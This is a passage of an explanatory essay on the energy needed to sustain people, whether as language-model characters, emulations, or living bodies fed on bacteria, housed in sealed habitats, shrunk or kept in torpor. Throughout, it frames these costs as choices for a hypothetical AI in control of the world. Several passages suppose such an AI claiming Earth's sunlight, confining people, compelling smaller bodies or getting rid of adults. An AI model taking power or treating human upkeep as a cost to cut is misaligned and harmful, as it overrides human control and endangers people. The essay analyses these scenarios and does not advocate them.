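| Model and conditions | Joules per spoken token | What the figure includes | Average watts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, 512 conversations at once | 0.15 | Chips | 0.3 | Chung and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 32B, long hidden reasoning | 3.5 | Chips | 7 | Chung and colleagues |
| Models over 200 billion weights, 300-token replies | 3.7 | Servers and cooling | 7.4 | Oviedo and colleagues |
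| Llama 3.1 8B, working text of 5,000 tokens | 0.20 | Chips | 0.4 | Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, working text of 68,000 tokens | 2.35 | Chips | 4.7 | Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B, no sharing | 4.9 | Chips | 9.8 | Chkir and colleagues |

### Slowing, pausing and storing

At a tenth of human speed, a character would need about 0.2 watts instead of 2, but as with an emulation, each year of experience would take the same energy as at full speed. Slowing characters down therefore helps an AI that values the number of people existing at a given time, but not one that values how much life they experience.

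Running slowly can also let more characters share a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB200 NVL72* (2026) reports tests of a large Chinese model on coding work. When each user received 200 tokens a second, a chip handled 3,017 tokens a second in total. At 100 tokens a second per user, it handled 65,387, about 22 times as many. At 75, the total was slightly lower than at 100. A character that talks at human speed needs only 3 tokens a second, so it already gets this benefit and would probably gain little more by running slower than a person.

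Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could also run at least thousands of times faster than people, since computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that doubling the speed would take close to twice the hardware, even well beyond human speed. A year of experience would then cost about the same at any of those speeds. Measurements by SemiAnalysis suggest that for language models, the cost starts rising with speed sooner. Going from 100 tokens a second, about 33 times human talking speed, to 200 makes each token take about 22 times as much of a chip's time.

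Pausing a character can stop its power use altogether. With a working text of 68,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B occupies about 9 gigabytes of fast memory, but the text alone takes up only a few hundred kilobytes. The computer can save the text, clear the memory for another character, and process the text again later. Processing it again takes about 1,200 joules, based on figures from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, which is as much as the character would use in ten minutes at 2 watts. An AI could therefore run characters in shifts, or run each one only when something happened to it.

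Storing characters without running them takes almost no resources. *S²-MAS* (2026), a system for simulating whole societies, comes with 500 million personas based on 36 facts about each household. Profiles of real people can be much richer and still be small. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes each person by their answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Profiles of that length for eight billion people would fill about 1 petabyte, an eighth of what Sandberg and Bostrom allow for one spiking-network brain. They would fit on about 35 large hard drives, which need no power while switched off. A stored profile has no experiences, so storage alone would satisfy only a preference under which records count as people, or a preference for being able to run them later, even if nobody ever does.

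### Bodies and surroundings

On 2026 hardware, the complete simulated body described earlier would use about 100 watts, fifty times as much as the character, and convincing surroundings would use several times more. A character that exists in text needs almost none of this. If she picks up a cup, the program can generate a dozen-token sentence describing it without calculating the muscles in her arm. It can also leave the inside of a wall or the far side of a hill undecided until somebody looks.

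A simulated character that can see uses more energy. Chung and colleagues found that models given images used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as models given only text, and models given video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. At 15 times, a 2-watt character would need 30 watts.

The simulation also has to produce what the character sees, and AI video generators use energy very wastefully. In the same tests, the HunyuanVideo model used 1.16 megajoules to make a clip of 129 frames. At 24 frames a second, the clip lasts a little over five seconds, so generating video in real time would take over 200 kilowatts for one viewer. The video that needed the least energy in the tests took 26 kilojoules. An ordinary computer game draws its scenes in real time on a few hundred watts, so an AI trying to save energy would probably use conventional graphics or text.

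The characters can also share a world:

watts per person = character + own view + (shared world ÷ inhabitants)

The shared part includes the weather, the buildings and the position of every object, which the computer works out only once for everyone. If that took 10 kilowatts, it would add 1 watt per inhabitant in a population of 10,000 and 0.01 watts in a population of a million. The energy needed for each character's own view doesn't fall as the population grows. Giving a character company takes little extra energy, because the other characters are already running. Based on figures from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B uses about 0.02 joules to take in a token of another character's speech, a tenth of what it uses to produce one with a short working text.

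### How closely the characters match real people

Social scientists already use characters like these in place of survey respondents, and have tested how well they match particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money, took part in five experiments, and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They repeated the tests two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person's answers were.

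The team then gave a language model each person's interview, survey answers or both, and had it answer other questions as that person would. In the November 2026 version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, characters based on both sources gave the person's own answer to 72.8 percent of the General Social Survey questions, compared with 69.4 percent for characters based on interviews alone and 60.4 percent for those based only on demographic facts, such as age and race. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time.

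Always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 59.3 percent. The best prompted characters therefore covered about two-thirds of the distance between that score and how well people match their own answers. A smaller model that the team trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better, at 75.2 percent.

An earlier version of the study became known for its 85 percent figure. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was 85 percent of the participants' own consistency, not 85 percent of their answers. It also notes that the tests cover questionnaires and set tasks. They do not show whether a character could pass for the person in conversation, especially with someone who knew them well, or over a long period.

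Peng and colleagues got much weaker results from a broader test. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects from creativity to luxury goods, with 1,784 people whose profiles they already had. They then compared each person's answers with those of the person's "digital twin" across 164 outcomes. Their accuracy score depends on the size of the error, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. Adding hundreds of personal answers to basic demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy.

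The twins did slightly better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but the average correlation was only 0.20, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. Their answers also tended to be stereotyped and varied less than those of real people.

Park and colleagues later checked for several of these faults. Their characters based on interviews and surveys matched the real person 73 percent of the time and a generic character 64 percent of the time, so they captured something individual. The newer model may explain some of the improvement. The test was also easier in that most of the questions resembled survey questions whose answers the model had already been given. The study is therefore good evidence that a character can reproduce a person's opinions, but the work by Peng and colleagues is a better guide to how it would respond to something new.

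Both teams found that the characters behave too rationally. In the economic games, the most detailed profiles gave an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than assuming that everybody plays the average move. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that twins decide more like *Homo economicus*, the calculating figure of economics textbooks, than like real people.

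If an AI simulated characters' whole lives, the characters would also need to change realistically over time. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) put personas played by 36 models through sequences of events and compared the results with published psychology research. On average, the models got the direction of known relationships between psychological variables right 84 percent of the time, but they did not reproduce how one person's states vary together from moment to moment, or how often people give each answer.

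Matching the behaviour of groups takes fewer resources than matching that of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 percent of the time, slightly better than two larger commercial models, but it was less accurate than they were on new questions. For individuals, when Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. An AI that judged its characters by such surveys could therefore give them very short memories.

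### Whether a character counts

These studies compare what characters and people say and choose, but do not test whether a character feels anything. Whether it does could matter a great deal to an AI that wanted humans to flourish. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious, and argue that digital minds could get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. Digital minds would not need physical housing or transport, and would not suffer from disease or ageing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a 120-fold difference.

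Digital minds would also be easy to make, because a computer could copy an adult mind almost at once, while a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If a million identical copies had identical experiences, the computer would need to calculate those experiences only once, so an AI that wanted a large population and counted every copy as a person could reach a million with the computation needed for one.

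Even a conscious digital mind might not need to resemble a human closely. It could have wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. It could also be smaller than a human mind. Much of the brain processes detailed vision, yet blind people are just as aware as anyone else, so Shulman and Bostrom doubt that awareness requires a whole human brain. If well-being grows more slowly than energy use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most well-being per joule. An AI would have reason to make them only if it counted such small minds as human.

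Shulman and Bostrom also propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same abilities and the same conscious experience, whatever they are made of. An AI that used this standard could accept an accurate emulation, but to accept a character in a language model, it would need some reason to think the character had experiences like a person's. Another AI might accept only living bodies, which would rule out both.

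## What a living person costs to keep

An AI that accepted only living bodies would have to feed and house them. The power this takes depends heavily on what the estimate includes. A human body uses about 100 watts of food energy, but each person's share of the sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 21 megawatts.

### The brain and the body

The average person eats about 2,150 kilocalories a day, a figure used by Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*. In watts, that is:

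2,150 kilocalories × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds = 104 watts

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that the brain uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy. That is 21 to 26 watts, close to the usual figure of 20 watts.

Nearly all of this energy leaves the body as heat, so spacecraft designers need good estimates of it. *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (Anderson, Ewert and Keener, 2018), NASA's handbook of planning figures, gives an average heat output of 139 watts for an 82-kilogram male astronaut who exercises for half an hour a day. He gives off 88 watts asleep and more than 800 at the end of a hard workout. In the handbook's formula, each extra kilogram of a man's weight adds about 1 watt to the average, so smaller people need less food.

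The 20-watt figure is useful for comparing brains with computers, but a brain needs a body to supply it with oxygen and sugar. The smallest sensible figure for keeping a person alive is therefore the whole body's 100 watts, which has to come from food.

### Food made with electricity

Most food comes from farms, but a factory could make it with electricity. Leger and colleagues calculated how much energy it would take to feed animals and people on bacteria. In one design, machines capture carbon dioxide from the air, and an electrolyser splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. The bacteria combine hydrogen with oxygen to get the energy they need to build their cells from the carbon dioxide.

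About 70 percent of the electrolyser's energy ends up in the hydrogen, and 32 percent of the hydrogen's energy ends up in the bacteria. A kilogram of dried bacteria contains 20 megajoules, so the hydrogen for it takes:

20 megajoules ÷ (0.70 × 0.32) = 89 megajoules

Carbon capture, fertiliser, stirring, cooling and drying add about 40 megajoules. The bacteria therefore contain 15 to 16 percent of the energy used to produce them, so supplying 104 watts of food this way takes about 670 watts of electricity.

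That figure is for animal feed. Bacteria are rich in nucleic acids, which the human body breaks down into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout. For human food, Leger and colleagues keep only the protein, which takes more processing and loses nearly half of the energy. Producing enough of this protein to supply all of a person's calories would take about 1,300 watts of electricity.

Nobody could stay healthy on protein alone, and Leger and colleagues propose it only as a supplement. Producing the 80 grams of protein a person eats in a day would take about 190 watts. For a full diet, a process that removed the nucleic acids but kept the fats and carbohydrates would probably need between 670 and 1,300 watts. These figures use growth efficiencies from laboratory experiments and exclude the energy needed to build the factories. About 1 kilowatt per person is therefore a plausible target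 for an AI with good biotechnology, but no factory has yet fed anyone this way.

The method also saves land. On a sunny site, solar panels covering 20 square metres could power the production of one person's protein. Soybeans, the staple crop with the highest protein yield, need about 250 square metres.

### The sunlight on a field

Crops need much more land because photosynthesis stores little of the energy in sunlight. Plants can use only light with wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometres, which carries a little under half of the Sun's energy. A leaf needs at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar, and the plant then burns some of the sugar to grow and stay alive.

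*Bioregenerative Life Support for Sustainability in Space* (Wheeler, 2022) gives a practical upper limit on crop growth of about 1 gram of dry plant per mole (6 × 10^23) of photons that plants can use. A mole of these photons carries about 220 kilojoules, and a gram of dry plant contains about 17 kilojoules. The best crops therefore store about 8 percent of the energy in usable light, or 3 to 4 percent of the total energy in sunlight, and people can eat perhaps half of the plant.

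Ordinary fields do far worse, because they are bare for part of the year and often too cold or too dry. Leger and colleagues put the average yield of wheat at 1,390 kilocalories per square metre per year. Cropland receives roughly 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons, so the grain contains only about 0.09 percent of the energy that falls on the field. A person living entirely on wheat would need 565 square metres, which receive about 113 kilowatts of sunlight. Maize yields nearly twice as many calories, so a person living on it would need only about 60 kilowatts of sunlight.

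Real diets need more land. The nine staple crops that Leger and colleagues compared cover about 970 square metres per person and produce roughly twice the calories that people eat. Livestock eat much of the surplus, and some of it becomes fuel or goes to waste. The world's cropland covers about 1,900 square metres per person and receives about 380 kilowatts of sunlight per person. Farmers also graze animals on a much larger area. In total, food production takes up more than a third of the world's land, which is at least 6,000 square metres per person and receives at least 1.2 megawatts of sunlight per person.

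A watt of sunlight is worth less than a watt of electricity. The median solar farm converts only 4.9 percent of the sunlight on its site, partly because of the gaps between rows of panels. An AI that replaced one person's wheat field with a solar farm of that efficiency would get about 5.5 kilowatts of electricity. Growing bacteria to feed the same person would take an eighth to a quarter of that, leaving the rest for other uses. An AI that wanted living people but had other uses for the land would therefore have good reason to stop growing crops.

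### Living in a sealed habitat

An AI that wanted the Earth's surface for something else could also move people into sealed buildings or space. Each day, a person needs 0.83 kilograms of oxygen, 0.62 kilograms of dry food, about 3.6 kilograms of water for drinking and cooking, and 26 kilograms for washing, according to NASA figures that Wheeler cites. Machines on the International Space Station already recycle much of the air and water, but growing the food takes far more space and power.

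Wheeler (2017), in *Agriculture for Space*, estimates that 50 square metres of crops can feed one person and that 20 square metres supply enough oxygen. Experiments on the ground support the food estimate reasonably well. At Lunar Palace 1 in Beijing, 69 square metres of crops supplied 55 percent of the food for three people over 105 days. At that rate, a full diet takes about 42 square metres per person. A Japanese facility used 150 square metres to provide a nearly complete diet for two people and two miniature goats, which ate the leaves and stems.

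Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona, grew its crops in soil and needed much more land. Its 2,000 square metres of farmland supplied about 80 percent of the food for eight people over two years, so a full diet there would have taken about 310 square metres per person.

Crops need less space in a small, bright room than in a field, but lighting them with electric lamps takes a lot of power. BIOS-3, a Soviet experiment in Siberia, housed crews of three for up to six months. Its plants supplied all of their oxygen and up to 70 percent of their food. Twenty 6-kilowatt xenon lamps lit each 20-square-metre growing chamber day and night. In one two-month test, two chambers produced 37.4 kilograms of dry edible food, or 0.62 kilograms a day, which is one person's ration. At full power, the lamps in those two chambers drew 240 kilowatts.

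Wheeler reports a light level of up to 1,000 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, or about 9 kilowatts over both chambers, so less than 4 percent of the electricity reached the plants as usable light. The BIOS-3 figure therefore reflects the lamps of the 1970s much more than the needs of a person.

NASA's planning figures have a similar problem. Anderson and colleagues list a menu made almost entirely from home-grown crops, which takes 65 square metres per person, 46 of them for soybeans. They allow 2.6 kilowatts per square metre for lamps, fans and pumps, or 170 kilowatts per person. This assumes sodium lamps at full brightness, but soybeans need only moderate light for 12 hours a day.

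The crops on the menu need a total of about 2,200 moles of photons a day. LEDs tested in 2014 produced 1.66 micromoles of photons per joule, so supplying this light would take an average of 15 kilowatts if all of it reached the leaves. The menu provides only 7.7 megajoules of food energy a day, and providing the average person's 9 megajoules would increase the lighting power to about 18 kilowatts.

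Fans and cooling can add a lot to that. *NASA's Contributions to Vertical Agriculture* (Wheeler, 2015) lists the equipment of a 20-square-metre test chamber at the Kennedy Space Center. Its 96 lamps drew 38 kilowatts, while its two blowers were rated at 60 kilowatts together and its heater at 100 kilowatts. Wheeler notes that the chamber was not designed to save energy.

At the limit of 1 gram of plant per mole of light, and if people can eat half of each plant, growing 0.62 kilograms of food a day under lamps takes about 1,240 moles of light, or 8.6 kilowatts with the 2014 LEDs. A perfect red LED, producing about 5.5 micromoles per joule, would cut this to 2.6 kilowatts. Even then, the crops would need at least twice as much electricity as the bacteria.

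Mirrors could replace the lamps. In a NASA-funded test, collectors and optical fibres delivered 40 to 50 percent of the incoming sunlight to a plant chamber. In space near the Earth, where sunlight is constant and stronger than on the ground, about 11 square metres of such collectors could light enough crops to feed one person. They would intercept about 15 kilowatts of sunlight, compared with the 113 kilowatts that fall on a wheat field that feeds one person.

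A sealed habitat also needs a lot of equipment. By NASA's figures, growing chambers have a mass of about 100 kilograms per square metre, including the plants and water, or 6.6 tonnes for the 65-square-metre menu. Supplying the full 170 kilowatts on Mars would take roughly another 15 tonnes of nuclear reactor and 29 tonnes of cooling equipment. Efficient lamps would considerably reduce both. Most of this equipment would only need to be installed once, but each person's chambers would also need about 250 kilograms of replacement parts a year and over two hours of work a day, which the residents could do themselves, as the crews of these experiments did.

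None of these habitats has supported anyone for a lifetime, and they all relied on outside help. BIOS-3's crews ate stored meat, and the two-month test used about 20 kilograms of added fertiliser salts and acid. The experiments show that crops can keep a few people alive in a small space for months or years, but they are weak evidence that billions of people could live this way indefinitely.

### The energy for a decent life

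People need much less to stay alive than most of them would want. *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much energy everyone would need in 2050 for a simple but comfortable life. It lists what that life requires, including 15 square metres of living space per person, a comfortable indoor temperature, clean water, a refrigerator, health care, schooling, a phone and several thousand kilometres of travel a year. It then adds up the energy needed to provide these with the most efficient technology available.

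The average was 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or 485 watts. Countries ranged from about 410 to 580 watts, depending on factors such as climate and how far people have to travel. Using a different method, Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Decent Living Gaps and Energy Needs Around the World* that providing decent living standards for everyone after 2040 would take 156 exajoules a year, or about 540 watts per person for a population of a little over nine billion.

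Both estimates assume that everyone gets only the minimum, and few societies share things out so evenly. Millward-Hopkins (2022), in *Inequality Can Double the Energy Required to Secure Universal Decent Living*, found that even the amount of inequality people tend to consider fair would raise the energy requirement by about 40 percent. That would bring 485 watts to about 680.

Actual energy use is several times higher. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, or about 2,400 watts per person, and the average American uses more than 9,000. Part of the difference from 485 watts arises because the world total includes heat that power stations and engines waste, while the decent-living estimates count energy as it reaches the user. The rest comes from less efficient equipment and from people consuming more than the minimum.

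The decent-living figure includes fuel for tractors and energy for making fertiliser, but not the sunlight on the crops. It also assumes that the planet provides breathable air, rain and a tolerable climate, so it counts no energy for them. If an AI fed people on bacteria and gave them the goods on the list, each person would need about 1.2 to 1.8 kilowatts. That is still less than people use now, although a sealed habitat would need some extra power to recycle air and water.

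### What watts leave out

A kilowatt is the same amount of power whether it comes from solar panels in a desert or from burning a rainforest. Researchers use measures based on land and plant growth to compare how such sources affect the living world.

The ecological footprint measures the area of land and water needed to provide what people consume and to absorb their waste. It is expressed in global hectares, which are hectares of average productivity. The Global Footprint Network, which maintains the accounts, estimates humanity's footprint at about 2.6 global hectares per person, while the planet has only about 1.5 available per person. By this measure, people use the Earth's resources about 1.7 times as fast as nature renews them.

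About 60 percent of the footprint is the area of forest needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions. Without that, the footprint would be about 1 global hectare per person, which the planet can sustain. An AI that supplied people with clean electricity could therefore remove most of the excess without reducing the population. But the footprint is a poor guide to other kinds of damage because it does not directly count extinctions, eroded soil or polluted rivers.

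Haberl, Erb and colleagues (2007) estimated in *Quantifying and Mapping the Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production in Earth's Terrestrial Ecosystems* that people take or prevent about 24 percent of the plant growth that land would produce without them. Harvesting accounts for about half of this. Most of the rest is growth lost because people have replaced forest with less productive fields or covered the ground with buildings.

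The chemical energy in the plant matter involved amounts to about 18 terawatts, or about 3,000 watts for each person alive in 2000. That is similar to the power people get from fuels and electricity, but it comes directly from food that wild animals and other organisms could have eaten. Feeding people on bacteria would return much of it to wild organisms, provided the AI let the fields grow wild again.

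### The whole Earth

The widest boundary includes all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a small disc of radius r at a distance d, and it intercepts a fraction r² ÷ 4d² of the light:

(6.4 × 10^6 metres)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10^11 metres)²) = 4.5 × 10^-10

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17. That is about 21 megawatts for each of the 8.2 billion people on Earth.

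Yudkowsky's essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, treats this fraction as what an AI would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight. He also says an AI that wanted to keep people alive could run every human body on 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts for each of eight billion people. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In his Arnault comparison, the Earth's sunlight is worth $77, so on that scale the power for the bodies is worth about 0.04 cents.

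The two figures differ by a factor of about 200,000, for three reasons:

1. A wheat field receives about 1,100 times as much energy as people get from eating the grain.
2. The world has about 3.4 times as much cropland as it would need if everyone lived on wheat.
3. The whole Earth receives about 55 times as much sunlight as the cropland does. Crops cover only about 3 percent of the planet's surface, and about 40 percent of the sunlight never reaches the ground.

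The table shows the power at each boundary. The rows cover different forms of energy, so they do not all represent the same loss to an AI.

| Accounting boundary | Power per person | Form of energy | Total for 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 watts | Food | 0.16 terawatts |
| Whole body | 100 watts | Food | 0.8 terawatts |
| Decent living, not counting sunlight on crops | 485 watts | Fuel and electricity, as delivered | 4 terawatts |
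| Full diet from bacteria | 0.7 to 1.3 kilowatts | Electricity | 5.5 to 11 terawatts |
| Actual energy use | 2.4 kilowatts | Fuel and electricity, including losses | 20 terawatts |
| Full diet from crops under lamps | 9 to 170 kilowatts | Electricity | 70 to 1,400 terawatts |
| Wheat field for one person | 113 kilowatts | Sunlight | 930 terawatts |
| All cropland | 380 kilowatts | Sunlight | 3,100 terawatts |
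| All farmland, including pasture | at least 1.2 megawatts | Sunlight | 10,000 terawatts |
| Whole Earth | 21 megawatts | Sunlight | 170,000 terawatts |

### Choosing a boundary

Yudkowsky's estimate of 800 gigawatts is too low for keeping people alive without farms, because it counts the energy in the food but not the energy needed to make it. Making the food with bacteria would take 5.5 to 11 terawatts of electricity, and people would also need warmth, clean water and air. A better estimate for bare survival in a sealed habitat is therefore something over 1 kilowatt per person, rather than 100 watts.

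A comfortable life in such a place would take closer to 2 kilowatts per person, or about 16 terawatts for everyone. Solar cells with an efficiency of 20 percent could supply that from about 0.05 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI could provide this much power to people and still keep almost all of the planet's sunlight for itself, but whether it would do so depends on its goals.

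This arrangement would satisfy an AI that cared only about health and comfort, but many people would object to losing the outdoors. An AI that cared about what existing people want might also have to keep the forests, oceans and weather, which depend on sunlight. Infrared waste heat from solar collectors between the Sun and the Earth could help keep the planet warm, but plants cannot grow by infrared light. An intact biosphere therefore needs close to the full 21 megawatts per person. The AI would also have to leave the planet's 6 × 10^24 kilograms of matter in place, which is not included in any figure in watts.

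Feeding twice as many people on bacteria takes twice as much electricity, but the biosphere receives the same sunlight however many people share it. Halving the population from eight billion to four billion would raise the sunlight per person to about 42 megawatts without reducing the total. The same light also sustains millions of other species, so an AI that valued them too would have no reason to attribute all of it to humans.

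## Smaller bodies and pared-down biological lives

An AI that accepted only living human bodies could still change those bodies, much as farmers bred hens to lay faster. The obvious change is to make people smaller, because small animals need less food. Kleiber's law, which the biologist Max Kleiber proposed in the early 1930s, gives a rough idea of how much less:

resting power in watts ≈ 3.4 × (mass in kilograms)^0.75

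For a 70-kilogram person this comes to about 82 watts, and activity brings the average to roughly the 100 watts calculated earlier. Because the exponent is below 1, energy use falls more slowly than mass, so an animal with a sixteenth of the mass uses an eighth of the energy.

### How much a smaller body saves

A person shrunk to half their height with the same proportions would have an eighth of their original mass, because length, width and depth all halve. Their energy use would fall to (1/8)^0.75, or about a fifth, of what it was. If they had needed 100 watts from food, they would now need 21.

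A person 10 centimetres tall would be a seventeenth of the usual height and weigh about 14 grams. By the same law, they would need about 0.2 watts, or a gram of dry food a day.

Biologists have no agreed explanation for the exponent of 0.75, and some prefer two-thirds, the value expected if heat loss through the skin set the rate. With two-thirds, the half-height person would need 25 watts and the 10-centimetre person 0.35, so the choice makes little difference here. A more serious problem is that the law comes from comparisons between species and may not hold when one species shrinks.

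The brain is a much bigger problem. If the 10-centimetre person's brain shrank in proportion, it would weigh 0.3 grams, about as much as a mouse's. At the usual human density of neurons, it would contain about 18 million of them instead of 86 billion. A normal brain would not fit, because its 1.4 litres of tissue would make a ball 14 centimetres across.

Neurons can shrink only so far. Aldo Faisal and colleagues calculated in 2005 that nerve fibres thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would fire at random, because a single ion channel opening by chance could set off a spike. Parrots and crows pack about twice as many neurons into each gram of brain as monkeys do, so a redesigned human brain might be somewhat smaller with the same number of neurons, but it could not be thousands of times smaller.

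A half-height person with a full-sized brain would need about 37 watts, 20 for the brain and 17 for everything else. Shrinking the body further could save at most 17 watts, because the brain would still need 20. The minimum power for a living person therefore depends mostly on how small a brain can be and still support a human mind.

### People with very small brains

The best evidence comes from people with microcephalic osteodysplastic primordial dwarfism type II (MOPD II), a rare inherited condition. *Microcephalic Osteodysplastic Primordial Dwarfism, Type II* (Bober and Jackson, 2017) reports that affected adults are on average as tall as a child of almost four and as heavy as a five-year-old, with the head circumference of a five- or six-month-old baby. If brain volume varies with the cube of head circumference, their brains weigh roughly 600 grams, less than half the usual 1,400.

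Even so, Bober and Jackson describe the intellectual development of people with the condition as "surprisingly typical". GeneReviews' *Microcephalic Osteodysplastic Primordial Dwarfism Type II*, a reference article for doctors, puts it in the typical to borderline range and adds that their social skills are excellent. Some have attended college, though many find it hard to live independently. The only people with moderate or severe intellectual impairment had suffered strokes.

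Strokes are common because the condition damages blood vessels. Of 47 people described in GeneReviews, 25 had aneurysms in the brain and eight had heart attacks, at an average age of 24. Without treatment, many die as young adults. These problems may come from the mutation, which disrupts cell division, rather than from small size itself. An AI with good biotechnology might find a safer way to make people this small, but nobody has shown that a safer way exists.

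Other forms of primordial dwarfism have worse effects on the mind. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* (2023) lists the classic signs of Seckel syndrome as an adult height of about 120 centimetres, a head circumference of 39 to 42 centimetres and some intellectual disability. These heads are only slightly smaller than those of adults with MOPD II, so a brain's development probably matters as well as its size.

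*Homo floresiensis*, an extinct relative of modern humans from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a still smaller brain. The most complete skeleton, LB1, belonged to an adult about a metre tall with a brain the size of a newborn's, according to *What Is the Hobbit?* (Powledge, 2006). *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* gives a volume of 380 to 430 cubic centimetres. A brain that size would need about 6 watts if its tissue used energy at the same rate as human brain tissue.

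Some researchers have argued that LB1 was a modern human with a growth disorder. *A Critical Evaluation of the Down Syndrome Diagnosis for LB1* (2016) notes that other researchers had rejected several earlier diagnoses, including microcephaly and an underactive thyroid. Fossils from a second site on Flores make illness even less likely. These fossils are about 700,000 years old, far older than LB1, and *Early evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (2024) estimates that one of the individuals was 93 to 108 centimetres tall. A disease is unlikely to have produced such similar people so far apart in time.

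Excavators found stone tools in LB1's cave, but nobody knows whether *Homo floresiensis* could talk, so an AI might not count the species as human. People with MOPD II, whose brains weigh 600 grams, are a better guide because they talk, study and have friends. A brain that size needs about 9 watts. With a half-height body, the total would be about 26 watts, a quarter of what an average person needs.

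The table compares these cases. The food figures are estimates from Kleiber's law, with two exceptions. The second row uses published reductions, and the row with a full-sized brain adds 20 watts for the brain separately.

| Person | Mass | Brain | Food energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult, 170 cm | 70 kg | 1,400 g | 100 watts |
| 15 cm shorter | about 53 kg | – | 82 to 85 watts |
| Half height, full-sized brain | about 10 kg | 1,400 g | 37 watts |
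| Adult with MOPD II | about 19 kg | about 600 g | 37 watts |
| Half height, brain in proportion | 9 kg | 175 g | 21 watts |
| 50 cm tall, brain in proportion | 1.8 kg | 36 g | 6 watts |
| 10 cm tall, brain in proportion | 14 g | 0.3 g | 0.2 watts |

### Shrinking people to protect the climate

The philosophers Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) suggested in *Human Engineering and Climate Change* that people might volunteer to have smaller children to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. They calculated that making Americans 15 centimetres shorter on average, the reduction used in the table, would lower men's mass by 23 percent and metabolic rate by 15 percent, and women's by 25 and 18 percent. Kleiber's law gives reductions in metabolic rate of 18 percent for men and 19 percent for women, so the two methods roughly agree.

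Food is only part of the saving. Liao and colleagues pointed out that cars use more fuel to carry heavier people, and that larger people need more fabric and wear out shoes, carpets and furniture faster. Housing needs might shrink even more than food needs, since a half-height person could fit the same rooms, at half scale, into a quarter of the floor area.

"Human Engineering and Climate Change" describes several ways to make people smaller. Parents using IVF could choose embryos likely to grow into shorter adults. Doctors could give children hormones that close the growth plates in their bones early, as some already do for extremely tall children. More speculatively, drugs could reduce a baby's size at birth. Babies at the lower edge of the normal range for length tend to become adults about 15 centimetres shorter.

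These methods work only on embryos or children. An AI that wanted smaller people would have to keep today's adults at full size until they died, or get rid of them. Shrinking people is therefore a slow way to reduce the upkeep of those now alive, and of little use to an AI that cares only about them.

In *On the limited appeal of human engineering*, Zwarthoed objected that the treatments could do serious harm. Hormones given to tall children can cause weight gain and fertility problems, and a drug that blocks growth hormone has caused gallstones and trouble processing sugar. Underfeeding children would be far cheaper, but it probably damages their brains. She thought the proposal gave no way to decide how much harm a smaller footprint could justify. An AI that cared about flourishing would face the same question, and one that counted only living bodies might choose underfeeding.

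Liao and colleagues expected many people to find the idea preposterous, but thought that attitudes could change and that tax breaks might persuade some parents. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas* argues that a voluntary scheme would be either unjust or ineffective, and that only a compulsory one could be both just and effective. Liao and colleagues ruled out compulsion, but an AI in control of the world might consider it.

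The artist Arne Hendriks has campaigned for people only 50 centimetres tall. Liao told Nautilus that at that size "you'd be eaten by cats". An AI could protect such small people from predators, but their brain size would still be a problem. Scaled down in proportion to the body, the brain would weigh 36 grams, less than a tenth as much as the brain of *Homo floresiensis*.

### Torpor

An AI could also keep people the same size and make their bodies less active. Hibernating animals enter torpor, a state in which they use much less energy than they do when asleep. Black bears are a useful comparison because they weigh about as much as people. In 2011 Øivind Tøien and colleagues reported that hibernating black bears used a quarter of their normal resting energy, although their body temperature stayed above 30°C. A person who could do the same would need about 20 watts.

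When ground squirrels hibernate, their metabolic rate falls to a few percent of normal, but they have to warm up every two or three weeks, and these warm periods use most of the energy they spend over the winter.

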